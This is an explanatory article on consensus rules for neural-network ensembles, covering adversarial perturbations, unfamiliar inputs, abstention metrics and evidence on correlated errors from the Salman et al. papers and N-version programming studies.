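# Consensus rules for neural-network ensembles: resisting adversarial perturbations and abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

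## Classifiers, adversarial perturbations and unfamiliar inputs

A consensus rule combines several neural networks, trained separately for the same task, and gives an answer only when enough of them agree. Otherwise the system abstains, and a person or a slower fallback method handles the case. In *Consensus-based Interpretable Deep Neural Networks with Application to Mortality Prediction*, Salman, Payrovnaziri and colleagues (2019) proposed such a rule to predict from hospital records whether heart-attack patients would die within a year. They wanted to protect against two known weaknesses of single networks. A tiny, deliberately computed change to an input can make a network give the wrong answer, and a network will often give a confident answer to an input that has nothing to do with its task. Whether agreement protects against either weakness depends on how often separately trained networks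 make the same mistake.

### From an input to a class

A classifier takes an input, for instance the pixel values of an image, and returns one class from a fixed list. A neural network does this through layers of arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, the weights, by adjusting them step by step until the network gives the right class for most of a large set of labelled examples. The last layer produces one score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores of K classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

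pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier returns the class with the largest value, and that value is the network's "confidence".

The formula gives no value for "none of these". The values sum to one whatever the input, so with ten classes the largest is always at least 0.1. In practice it is usually far higher. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network for reading digits. For 98.35% of them, the network put more than half of the total on a single digit, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Of these answers, 45.3% were fives and none were eights.

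Softmax values look like probabilities but need not match the actual rate of correct answers. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) reports a mean confidence of 0.981 on 1,000 images, of which the network classified 92.4% correctly. This mismatch matters less for abstaining. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out that a confidence threshold only requires right answers to rank above wrong ones, so the values themselves can be inaccurate.

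Research on this subject often uses two public image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each in greyscale with 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include airplane, cat and truck. MNIST is easy, and ordinary networks already had error rates below 1% on it in 2014. CIFAR-10 is somewhat harder, and Gogulapati's network misclassified 7.08% of the test images. Training that network took 47 minutes on one modest graphics processor, which helps explain why researchers who need many networks at once keep using such small images.

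### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, computed so that the classifier misclassifies x + δ. The definition needs a size limit because a large enough change can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, which makes the new class correct. Researchers mostly use one of two limits. The L∞ limit allows every pixel to change, but none by more than a fixed amount ε. The L2 limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others barely change. The inputs within the limit form a "ball" around x.

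Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used L∞ limits that have since become customary: 0.3 for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8 for CIFAR-10, where they run from 0 to 255. A person can still read MNIST digits after changes as large as 0.3, because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper. Above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can tell them apart.

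The simplest way to compute a perturbation is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Training relies on a loss J, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct class y, and it changes the weights θ in the direction that lowers J. The attack leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels in the direction that raises J:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

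The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so the attack changes every pixel by the full ε, up or down. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, the attack shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

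Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that this near-linear behaviour is the main cause of the phenomenon, but that claim has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind it and found that the attack works even though an image and its perturbed version usually lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one.

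A single large step is inaccurate where the loss bends, because the gradient at x describes the loss only close to x. Projected gradient descent therefore repeats the method in small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one. If a step takes the image outside the ball, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest permitted point, which is the "projection". For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 from a random starting point inside the ball. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the same L∞ limit of 16 on the 0–255 scale, one step fooled a standard photograph classifier on 49.2% of images and ten steps fooled it on 99.6%.

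Both methods need the gradient, which an attacker can compute directly only with the network's weights. An attack that uses the weights is called white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and must either try inputs and observe the outputs, or compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. White-box attacks can be much more effective. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbed images to harden it. Its accuracy was 50.0% when they ran a seven-step attack on the network itself, and 64.2% when they computed the perturbations with the same attack on a separately trained copy. A defence tested only against black-box attacks may therefore look better than it is. Against an ensemble, a white-box attacker can also try a joint attack, a search for one perturbation that fools several networks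 at once.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The other weakness, which needs no attacker, involves unfamiliar inputs, meaning inputs from outside the distribution of the training data ("out-of-distribution" in the literature). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a second distribution as out-of-distribution if nearly all of its probability mass lies where the training distribution has almost none. Its example is a picture of a car shown to a classifier of animals. In image classification, an input normally counts as unfamiliar if its class was not among those the network learned, so a blurry photograph of a dog is still familiar to a network that has learned dogs. Applying this test takes some care. When Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) assembled unfamiliar images for CIFAR-10 networks in *OpenOOD*, they had to remove 1,207 images from one of the collections because these showed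 CIFAR-10 classes.

*COOkeD* (2025) distinguishes near unfamiliar inputs, which differ from the training data in class but not much in style, from far ones, which look different as well. For a digit classifier, handwritten letters are near and photographs are far. For a CIFAR-10 network, small photographs of bottles or apples are near, and digits or textures are far. Researchers can also create near inputs by holding back classes, for example by training on six of the ten digits and testing on the other four.

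Low confidence identifies some unfamiliar inputs but misses many others. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports that an MNIST network had a mean confidence of 0.991 on digits, 0.821 on letters and 0.492 on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. A confidence threshold that accepts 95% of genuine digits also accepts 37.4% of the letters and about 0.3% of the photographs. For this network, the threshold therefore works well on inputs far from the training data and badly on those near it. The paper's CIFAR-10 network did not follow the same pattern. It was more confident on pictures of house numbers, which are nominally far from its training data, than on the objects of CIFAR-100, a sister collection with other classes (0.800 against 0.764). The equivalent threshold accepted more than 70% of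 each.

There is also a mathematical reason to distrust a network's confidence. Most image networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, so each class score is a piecewise linear function of the input. An input multiplied by an ever larger constant eventually enters one linear region and stays there. In that region each score changes linearly with the constant, at its own rate, so the top score's lead grows without limit. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the confidence tends to 1. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction.

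Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. To test whether confidence stays high within the permitted range, the authors scaled up noise images until the confidence reached 99.9%, then clipped the pixel values to that range. The digit network still had more than 95% confidence on 98.7% of the clipped images.

Existing remedies help more with inputs far from the training data than with near ones. When Hein and colleagues also trained the digit network to spread its confidence evenly across the classes on noise, its mean confidence on photographs fell to 0.101, close to the minimum of 0.1 for ten classes, but on letters it fell only to 0.752. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class comes to dominate far from the training data,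 but letters are not far from the data in that sense.

### Abstention, coverage and selective error

A classifier that may abstain has two parts, one that picks a class and one that decides whether to release it. Two numbers describe how it performs:

coverage = inputs answered / all inputs

selective error = wrong answers / inputs answered

The rejection rate is one minus the coverage. The rule for Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network, for example, rejected the images with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the softmax values spread over the classes. The counts below come from one training run and the 10,000 ordinary test images.

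| Answered | Rejected | Wrong answers given | Correct answers lost | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 708 | 0 | 100% | 7.08% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 281 | 573 | 90% | 3.12% |
| 8,482 | 1,518 | 174 | 984 | 84.82% | 2.05% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 8 | 4,300 | 50% | 0.16% |

Rejecting the first thousand inputs removes 427 errors. Going from 8,482 answers down to 5,000 removes only 166 more errors, along with 3,316 correct answers. How many inputs to reject depends on how harmful an error is compared with a referral.

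Selective error means little without coverage, since a system that rejects every input makes no errors. Papers treat that case differently. Gogulapati leaves the selective error undefined, while Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, set the accuracy to zero. Both measures also depend on which inputs are counted. Rejecting a familiar input gives up a chance to classify it correctly, but an unfamiliar input has no correct label among the options, so the ideal coverage for such inputs is zero. A single figure for a mixture of the two mostly reflects their proportions.

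### What "independently trained" means

Papers on ensembles often describe the members as independently trained, meaning that the networks share no weights and their training runs differed in some way. Often the runs differ only by chance. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve MNIST networks with different random seeds, which set the starting weights, the order of the examples and the units temporarily switched off during training. Salman and colleagues trained five networks with different widths, activation functions, optimisation methods and starting weights, but all on the same randomly chosen 90% of the patient records. Members can also be trained on different data, which is a bigger change and requires more labelled examples.

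Statistical independence is a much stronger condition. Two classifiers err independently if knowing that one is wrong on an input does not change the chance that the other is wrong. If each errs on 7% of inputs, independence implies that both err on 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.49% of inputs. If they err on exactly the same inputs, both err on 7%. Separate training does not determine where a real pair falls between these figures, because the classifiers may share training examples, wrong labels and ambiguous pictures.

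Classifiers may also choose the same wrong class, which is the most serious danger for a consensus rule. Goodfellow and colleagues computed perturbed digits against one network and tested two classifiers of quite different design on them. When a simple linear classifier and the network both misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a classifier based on distances to stored patterns, the figure was 54.3%. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would give 11%. Some of the excess probably comes from the digits themselves, since almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a distorted 4 for a 9 than for a 0.

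## The k-of-n rule and its first tests

The rule began as a way to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training examples. Salman and Liu (2019), in *Overfitting Mechanism and Avoidance in Deep Neural Networks*, required all members to agree and mentioned k of n only as a possible extension. Salman, Payrovnaziri and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Patient Mortality Prediction*, developed this extension as "(n, k) consensus" and tested it on digits and hospital records. They later revised the paper and retitled it *Consensus-based Interpretable Deep Neural Networks with Application to Mortality Prediction*, then published it in the proceedings of a neural-network conference in July 2020 as *DeepConsensus* (Salman, Payrovnaziri and colleagues, 2020). An unrelated earlier method, also called *DeepConsensus* (2018), relies on agreement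 between the layers of a single network.

### The algorithm

Each member i gives each class c a softmax value pᵢ(c). For each class separately, the algorithm sorts the n values from highest to lowest and keeps the k-th:

s(c) = the k-th highest of p₁(c), p₂(c), …, pₙ(c)

It then finds the class with the largest s(c) and answers with that class if its s(c) is greater than a threshold p_t. Otherwise it abstains and marks the input as ambiguous. A class therefore passes the threshold exactly when at least k members give it more than p_t.

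Suppose five members assign the class "8" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30 for one image, and p_t is 0.5. The fourth highest, 0.80, is above p_t, so the 4-of-5 rule answers "8". The fifth highest, 0.30, is below p_t, so "8" fails the 5-of-5 rule. No other digit can pass that rule either, because the first four members each have at most 0.20 left for the other digits.

When k equals n, s(c) is the lowest value any member gives. Salman and Liu used this form and illustrated it with three networks and three images. The rule classified the first image as an 8 at any threshold below 0.96. It classified the second as an 8 only at thresholds below 0.712, because the third network gave it a lower confidence. One network predicted a different class for the third image, and the rule rejected that image at every threshold of 0.1 or higher.

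### What k and the threshold do

The ensemble gives a wrong answer if k members support the same wrong class, and it rejects the input if n − k + 1 members withhold support from the right class and no other class gets k votes. Under the 4-of-5 rule, a wrong answer therefore takes four members and a rejection takes two. Under the 5-of-5 rule, they take five and one. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising k makes wrong answers harder to produce and correct answers easier to block.

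A member supports a class when its value for that class exceeds the threshold p_t. Its values sum to one, so if p_t is at least 0.5, it can support at most one class, which is the class it would choose on its own. Two classes could then both pass only if the ensemble had at least 2k members, which is impossible when k is greater than n/2.

With a smaller k, the rule can go against the majority. Suppose two of five members give "3" the values 0.99 and 0.98, while the other three each give "8" a value of 0.95. Under a 2-of-5 rule both digits pass, with s(3) = 0.98 and s(8) = 0.95, and the algorithm returns "3". The revised paper recommends a k close to n and a p_t of 0.5 or higher, which prevents this.

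When p_t is below 0.5, a member can support two classes at once. The hospital task has two classes, death within a year and survival. Suppose five members give death the values 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.45. The lowest value for death is 0.45 and the lowest for survival is 0.40. With p_t at 0.42, the printed 5-of-5 rule predicts death, although two members predicted survival.

Salman and colleagues probably did not run the rule as printed. The printed algorithm answers every input as p_t approaches zero, because softmax values are always positive. Yet they report that the 5-of-5 rule answered only about 75% of the hospital test records at thresholds below 0.5 (67% in the revised paper). They most likely also required the members to choose the same class, which the printed algorithm omits. In a two-class task, each member gives its chosen class a probability of at least 0.5, so once the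 members agree, a threshold below 0.5 has no effect. That would explain why a single coverage figure describes the whole range. This explanation is inferred from the coverage figures, but it fits their definition of a consistently classified input as one that several networks place "in the same class" with high probability.

If that reading is right, the effect of k depends on the number of classes. When five members choose between two classes, at least three always agree, so a 3-of-5 rule with a threshold below 0.5 never rejects an input and amounts to ordinary majority voting. With ten classes, five members can give five different answers, so the same rule can reject an input.

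When members differ in design, a fixed threshold p_t is stricter for those with smaller scores. Salman and Liu showed that continued training tends to enlarge a network's scores, which makes the softmax values more extreme without changing the chosen class. In their example, the scores 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 give the top class a softmax value of 0.579, and multiplying all four scores by 1.25 raises it to 0.657. A threshold of 0.6 would reject the first and accept the second, although only the scale of the scores has changed. Under unanimity, the least confident member therefore largely determines how many inputs the ensemble answers.

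### Voting, averaging and consensus on one input

Older methods combine classifiers in several ways. Plurality voting returns the class that most members choose, however few they are. Majority voting with rejection returns a class only if it gets more than half of the votes. Averaging returns the class with the highest mean softmax value across members. These rules give different results on the following made-up input, a smudged digit.

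| Member | "4" | "9" | "7" | "1" | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.214 | 0.554 | 0.118 | 0.114 | |

Plurality voting answers "4", which has two votes, while three other labels have one each. Majority voting abstains because no label has the three votes it needs. Averaging answers "9" because one member is nearly certain of it and the other four rank it a close second. The 4-of-5 rule with p_t at 0.5 abstains because the fourth-highest value is only 0.45 for "9" and 0.03 for "4".

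If p_t drops to 0.4, the rule as printed outputs "9", even with k equal to five. Every member gives "9" at least 0.45, so the algorithm counts all five as supporting a digit that four of them did not choose. It would abstain if the members also had to choose the same label.

Majority voting with rejection is the method most similar to the k-of-n rule. *Large Language Models Powered Multiagent Ensemble for Mitigating Hallucination* (2024) uses it to label written reports of heart tracings for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Seven language-model agents vote, and the label with the most votes wins if its share exceeds a threshold θ. If there is a tie or the share is too small, the report goes to a human expert. For example, if three agents vote for atrial fibrillation, two against and two for "uncertain", the report is labeled atrial fibrillation when θ is zero but goes to the expert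 when θ is 50%. With θ at 60%, a label would need five of the seven votes, which is equivalent to a 5-of-7 rule that requires agents to agree on a label but sets no confidence threshold.

The k-of-n rule of Salman and colleagues adds to threshold voting the requirement that each supporting member be confident. If three of five members predict "4" with a confidence of 0.55 and two predict "9", majority voting returns "4", but a 3-of-5 rule with the confidence threshold p_t set to 0.6 abstains because none of the three votes for "4" reaches the threshold.

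### The claim that ensembles cannot reject

Salman and Liu write that their rule differs from existing practice mainly in that it can abstain, whereas ensemble methods "do not reject any sample". Salman and colleagues likewise argue that ensemble methods would fail on most irrelevant inputs because these methods use voting only to improve performance.

This is true of plain plurality voting (apart from ties) and plain averaging, which always return a class. It is wrong about ensembles in general, and was already wrong in 2019. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a weighted majority vote that answers only when one side wins by a large enough margin. The method has guaranteed bounds on its error rate and on how often it abstains, and the number of candidate classifiers in the vote affects only the bound on abstention.

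Unanimity is also an older rule. *Multi-hypothesis classifier* (2019) restates, from earlier literature, a rule that accepts a class if all K classifiers choose it and otherwise rejects the input. It gives two variants that behave differently from k of n. One lets individual classifiers abstain, and accepts a class if at least one classifier votes for it and none votes for another. The other counts votes for the runner-up against the leading class, so a class with many votes is not accepted if a second class has nearly as many.

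The first variant treats doubt and contradiction differently from Salman and colleagues' rule. Suppose four members choose "4" with a value of 0.95, and the fifth gives no class more than 0.40. The 5-of-5 rule with p_t at 0.5 rejects the input, but the variant treats the fifth member as abstaining and answers "4". If the fifth member instead chooses "9" with a value of 0.95, the variant rejects the input and the 4-of-5 rule answers "4". The better response depends on whether the majority or the one member that confidently disagrees is more likely to be wrong.

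Abstaining ensembles have also been used to improve consistency rather than accuracy. Networks trained with different random seeds can disagree about the same person or object, so the ensembles in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* abstain to limit how often retraining would change a prediction. On seven datasets, they gave consistent predictions across different seeds, and across training sets that differed by one example, with low abstention rates.

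Averaging can also reject inputs if it has a threshold on the highest mean. On the smudged digit above, a threshold of 0.6 would reject the input and one of 0.5 would accept "9". The k-of-n rule is therefore best compared with a thresholded average at the same coverage. Salman and Liu compared their rule with single networks and left its relation to standard ensemble methods for later work.

### Three networks and a thousand digits

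Salman and Liu trained three networks of different designs on only 1,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training digits and tested them on 10,000 others. When the ensemble answered only if all three networks agreed, it answered 90% of the test digits and got 95% of those right, which was significantly better than any of the three networks alone. Any sensible way of skipping a tenth of the inputs should improve accuracy somewhat, so a single network that answers every input is a weak baseline.

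Their results at p_t = 0.99 allow a closer comparison, because they applied the same threshold to one network by itself.

| | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 3 alone | 2,935 | 2,926 | 9 | 29.35% | 0.31% |
| All three networks | 2,851 | 2,848 | 3 | 28.51% | 0.11% |

Every digit that the three networks answered together must also have passed network 3's own threshold, so the other two networks removed 84 of network 3's answers, 6 wrong and 78 right. The error rate among the removed answers was 7%, far above network 3's average of 0.31%, so the vetoes did pick out doubtful digits. But this comparison is based on only six errors. Raising network 3's threshold until it answered only 2,851 digits, as the three networks together did, might have removed some of the same errors, and the published counts are not enough to tell whether it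 would have.

With a high threshold, an ensemble can abstain mostly because one network lacks confidence, rather than because the networks disagree. At 0.99, network 3 alone rejected 7,065 digits, and the other two added 84.

The paper does not test adversarial perturbations. It argues that a perturbation would rarely fool all members of an ensemble at once, and that the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of members if they are independent. It leaves measuring this probability to further studies. *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Patient Mortality Prediction* was the follow-up.

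### Photographs and random records

For their first test of unfamiliar inputs, Salman and colleagues trained five networks on MNIST and showed them photographs from CIFAR-10, cropped and converted to the format of the digits. None of the photographs contains a valid digit, so the right response is always to abstain. Using dogs as an example, they counted how many networks agreed on each photograph and concluded that the networks respond almost at random. The 5-of-5 rule rejected most of the photographs.

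Random responses would have led the ensemble to reject almost every photograph. If each of five networks picked one of ten digits with equal probability, independently of the others, all five would agree on 1 photograph in 10,000, and four or more would agree on 46 in 10,000. Applying the confidence threshold could only lower these rates. Rejecting "a majority" is compatible with a far higher rate of agreement, so it gives little support to describing the responses as random.

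Networks also may not spread their answers evenly. In the noise test of Goodfellow and colleagues, 45.3% of the confident answers were fives. If five networks all favoured the same digit to that extent but were otherwise independent, they would agree on it for 1.9% of meaningless inputs, nearly 200 times as often as they would agree on any digit if all ten were equally likely.

Photographs are also an easy case. Hein and colleagues applied a confidence threshold to a single network trained on digits, which already stopped nearly all photographs but let through many handwritten letters. Salman and colleagues showed that unanimity can reject easy inputs. A test with letters, or with digits held back from training, would show more about what agreement adds.

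The revised paper also tests the five mortality networks from the hospital task on randomised inputs, and the 5-of-5 rule again rejected most of them. Chance agreement is a much bigger concern with only two classes. Five members choosing at random would be unanimous on 1 input in 16, and at least four would agree on 37.5% of inputs. A 4-of-5 rule without an effective confidence threshold would therefore answer that share of meaningless inputs even if the members had nothing in common. Unanimity also needs more members to give the same protection, because 14 members choosing at random between two classes are unanimous about as rarely as five choosing among ten.

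Randomised records also differ from the unfamiliar inputs a hospital is likely to see. A record from a patient with another disease, or from a hospital that measures things differently, would still have values that are plausible both individually and in combination. Networks trained on the same data could agree on such a record for the same bad reason, and testing on random values would not reveal this.

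### Perturbations against one member

Salman and colleagues computed adversarial perturbations against network 3, one of the five MNIST networks. They took the direction from the fast gradient sign method and used a binary search to find the smallest step in that direction that changes network 3's label. The search starts with one step that is too small and one that is large enough, then repeatedly tries the midpoint and keeps the half in which the label changes, until the two steps are nearly equal.

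With only one network attacked, the other four still classified most of the perturbed digits correctly, so the 4-of-5 rule did too. It rejected a few because network 5 had also misclassified them. According to the paper, the 5-of-5 rule rejects all the perturbed digits.

The result is limited evidence about stronger attacks because the search looked for the smallest step that fooled network 3. Along the chosen direction, each network changes its label at some distance from the original digit, and the search stops just past network 3's distance. Another network errs only if its own distance is as short or shorter, and there is no particular reason to expect that, since the direction came from network 3's gradient. The result shows that network 3 was usually the first to change its label, but not how much farther the step had to go to fool the others. A step twice as large might have fooled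 one more network or all four, and this test can't distinguish between those cases.

This helps to reconcile the result with that of Goodfellow and colleagues, who thought the most intriguing fact about adversarial perturbations was that they generalise "across architectures and training sets". A perturbation that barely fools the network it was made for is the least likely to transfer, and their MNIST tests used a fixed step of 0.25 instead of stopping at the first change of label.

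Unanimity was also almost certain to succeed in this test. The design guarantees that network 3 gives the wrong label, so if the other four are right, there is no unanimous class. Even if the other four had been fooled too, the ensemble would probably have abstained at a moderately high threshold. At the point where a network changes its label, its two top classes have equal softmax values, so neither can exceed 0.5. Just past that point, the wrong class is barely ahead, so a threshold of 0.6 on network 3 alone would reject nearly all of these images if the search was precise.

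To get a wrong answer from the 4-of-5 rule, an attacker must make four members support the same wrong digit with values above p_t, which requires a larger step or a joint attack on several members. Making the ensemble abstain is much easier. Under the 5-of-5 rule, the attacker only has to push one member's value for the right class down to p_t, and can choose the weakest member. Adding members makes a unanimous wrong answer harder to obtain, but it also gives an attacker who wants the ensemble to abstain more networks to choose from.

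## The argument from independent errors

Salman and colleagues expect agreement to filter out errors because they blame many errors on accidents of training, such as a network's random starting weights or its oversensitivity to some accidental feature of the data. Salman and colleagues write that "such random factors cannot happen consistently in multiple models", and conclude that more members will reduce these errors exponentially. The reasoning has four steps:

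1. Each member misclassifies few inputs.
2. Its errors come from accidents of training.
3. Accidents in separately trained members coincide only by chance.
4. The probability that k members err together therefore falls exponentially with k.

The last step assumes that the networks' errors are statistically independent, which separate training does not guarantee. Engineers tested the same assumption on computer programs in the 1980s, and researchers have since measured shared errors in large language models. Both groups found many more shared errors than would be expected if the errors were independent.

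### Five members with a 10% error rate

If each of n members errs with probability p, independently of the others, the number of members in error follows the binomial distribution:

P(at least k err) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. With five members and p = 0.1, exactly three err with probability 10 × 0.001 × 0.81 = 0.0081, exactly four with probability 5 × 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00045, and all five with probability 0.00001.

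When k members err, the ensemble gives a wrong answer only if they choose the same wrong class. The last column of the table assumes that there are ten classes and that members spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong ones. All figures are per million inputs, of which a single member would misclassify 100,000.

| Rule | At least k members err | At least k choose the same wrong class |
|---|---|---|
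| 3 of 5 | 8,560 | 121 |
| 4 of 5 | 460 | 0.7 |
| 5 of 5 | 10 | 0.0015 |

With only two classes there is only one way to be wrong, so the two columns would be identical.

The five hospital networks of Salman and colleagues provide a test of these predictions. Their error rates on the test records lie between 23% and 27%, and the product of the five rates is 0.1%. If the errors were independent, all five networks would be expected to be wrong on about half a record out of roughly 540. In the revised paper, the ensemble answered around 67% of the records under the 5-of-5 rule and got around 86% of those right, so all five networks were wrong on about 9%, or some 50 records.

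The networks also agreed on the right answer more often than independence predicts, on about 58% of records instead of 24%. Their shared behaviour raised both coverage and selective error. Five independent networks with the same accuracies would have answered only 24% of the records, with a selective error of 0.4% instead of 14%.

### Inputs differ in difficulty

Errors can coincide even when the accidents of training are truly independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why for programs written by different people, and their model also fits networks trained with different random seeds. Let q(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the share of all networks the training procedure could produce that misclassify x. On that one input, n members with independent seeds all err with probability q(x)ⁿ. For an input drawn at random,

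P(all n err) = mean of q(x)ⁿ ≥ (mean of q(x))ⁿ

The right-hand side is the value we would expect under independence, given the average error rate. For two members, the gap between the two sides is the variance of q. Independence therefore holds only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications. They compared varying difficulty to tossing two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

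The gap is much larger when some inputs are very hard. Suppose 5% of inputs have q = 0.9 and the other 95% have q = 0.01. Each member errs on 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.45% of inputs. All five err on 0.05 × 0.9⁵ + 0.95 × 0.01⁵, or 2.95%. If errors were independent, all five would err on 0.0545⁵, or about 5 inputs in 10 million, which is too low by a factor of about 60,000.

On any given input in this example, knowing that one member erred does not change the probability that the others err. Their errors overlap because the same inputs are hard for every network. The joint error rate still falls exponentially as the ensemble grows, but each new member reduces it by only a tenth. It would take 110 members to reach the rate that independence predicts for five. If every network fails on some inputs, for instance because similar training examples have wrong labels, then q is 1 on those inputs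 and adding members does not reduce the joint error rate there.

Majority voting gains even less. In the same example, a vote of three members is wrong on 4.89% of inputs and a vote of five on 4.96%, and the error rate approaches 5% as the ensemble grows. On an input with q above one half, a larger ensemble is more likely to have a wrong majority. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which seven programs do better than any smaller or larger number. Under a unanimity rule, adding members never makes a wrong consensus more likely.

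The independence assumption can also be badly wrong when no input is very hard. In another of their hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, no input has q above 0.1, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A majority vote then needs 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, although five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

The model counts joint errors even when the members give different wrong answers. If errors on the hard inputs above were spread evenly over nine wrong classes, all five members would agree on a wrong class for only 4 or 5 inputs per million. If each hard input resembled one particular wrong class, they would agree on it for nearly the full 2.95%. How much it helps to have many classes therefore depends on how the members' errors are spread among the wrong ones.

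### Programs written independently

The software counterpart of an ensemble is N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and a vote decides the result. Some of these systems also abstained. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed.

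Knight and Leveson ran the first experiment designed to test independence. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write an anti-missile program that reads simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove common faults. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

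The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than 0.1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults the experimenters found involved more than one program. Some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Two programs with this fault failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. But programs that shared a misconception did not always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding makes this comparison give wrong results in borderline cases. This fault caused between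 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs.

The programmers were students, and their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application and say that N-version programming may still work, only less well than the theory of independent failures predicts. Their data support this. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated from those data that an average program failed on 0.07% of inputs and an average 2-of-3 vote on 0.0037%, or 19 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, the vote would have failed about 480 times less often than a single program.

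Hatton argued from this kind of evidence in *N-version design versus one good version* (1997) that several versions are more reliable than one "good" version, and cost-effective in the long run. Littlewood and colleagues disputed how general this is, because Hatton's case depends on voting helping more as the individual programs improve. When they removed the least reliable programs from Knight and Leveson's data one at a time, the improvement from voting first fell from a factor of 19 to 7, then rose as high as 92. In a later experiment with 20 programs under six conditions, the factor ranged from 2 to 64 and was lowest where the programs were most reliable. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review, concluded that diversity clearly improves reliability but that there is no agreement on how much.

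The gain can be larger if the members come from different processes. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all programs come from one population, so that the same inputs are hard for all of them. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) let the development methods differ and showed that joint failures can then, in theory, be rarer than under independence. For example, two programs made by different methods never fail together if one method's programs fail only on inputs that the other's always handle correctly, but it is difficult to find two such methods.

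Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 screening tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to draw the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. These circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several tools.

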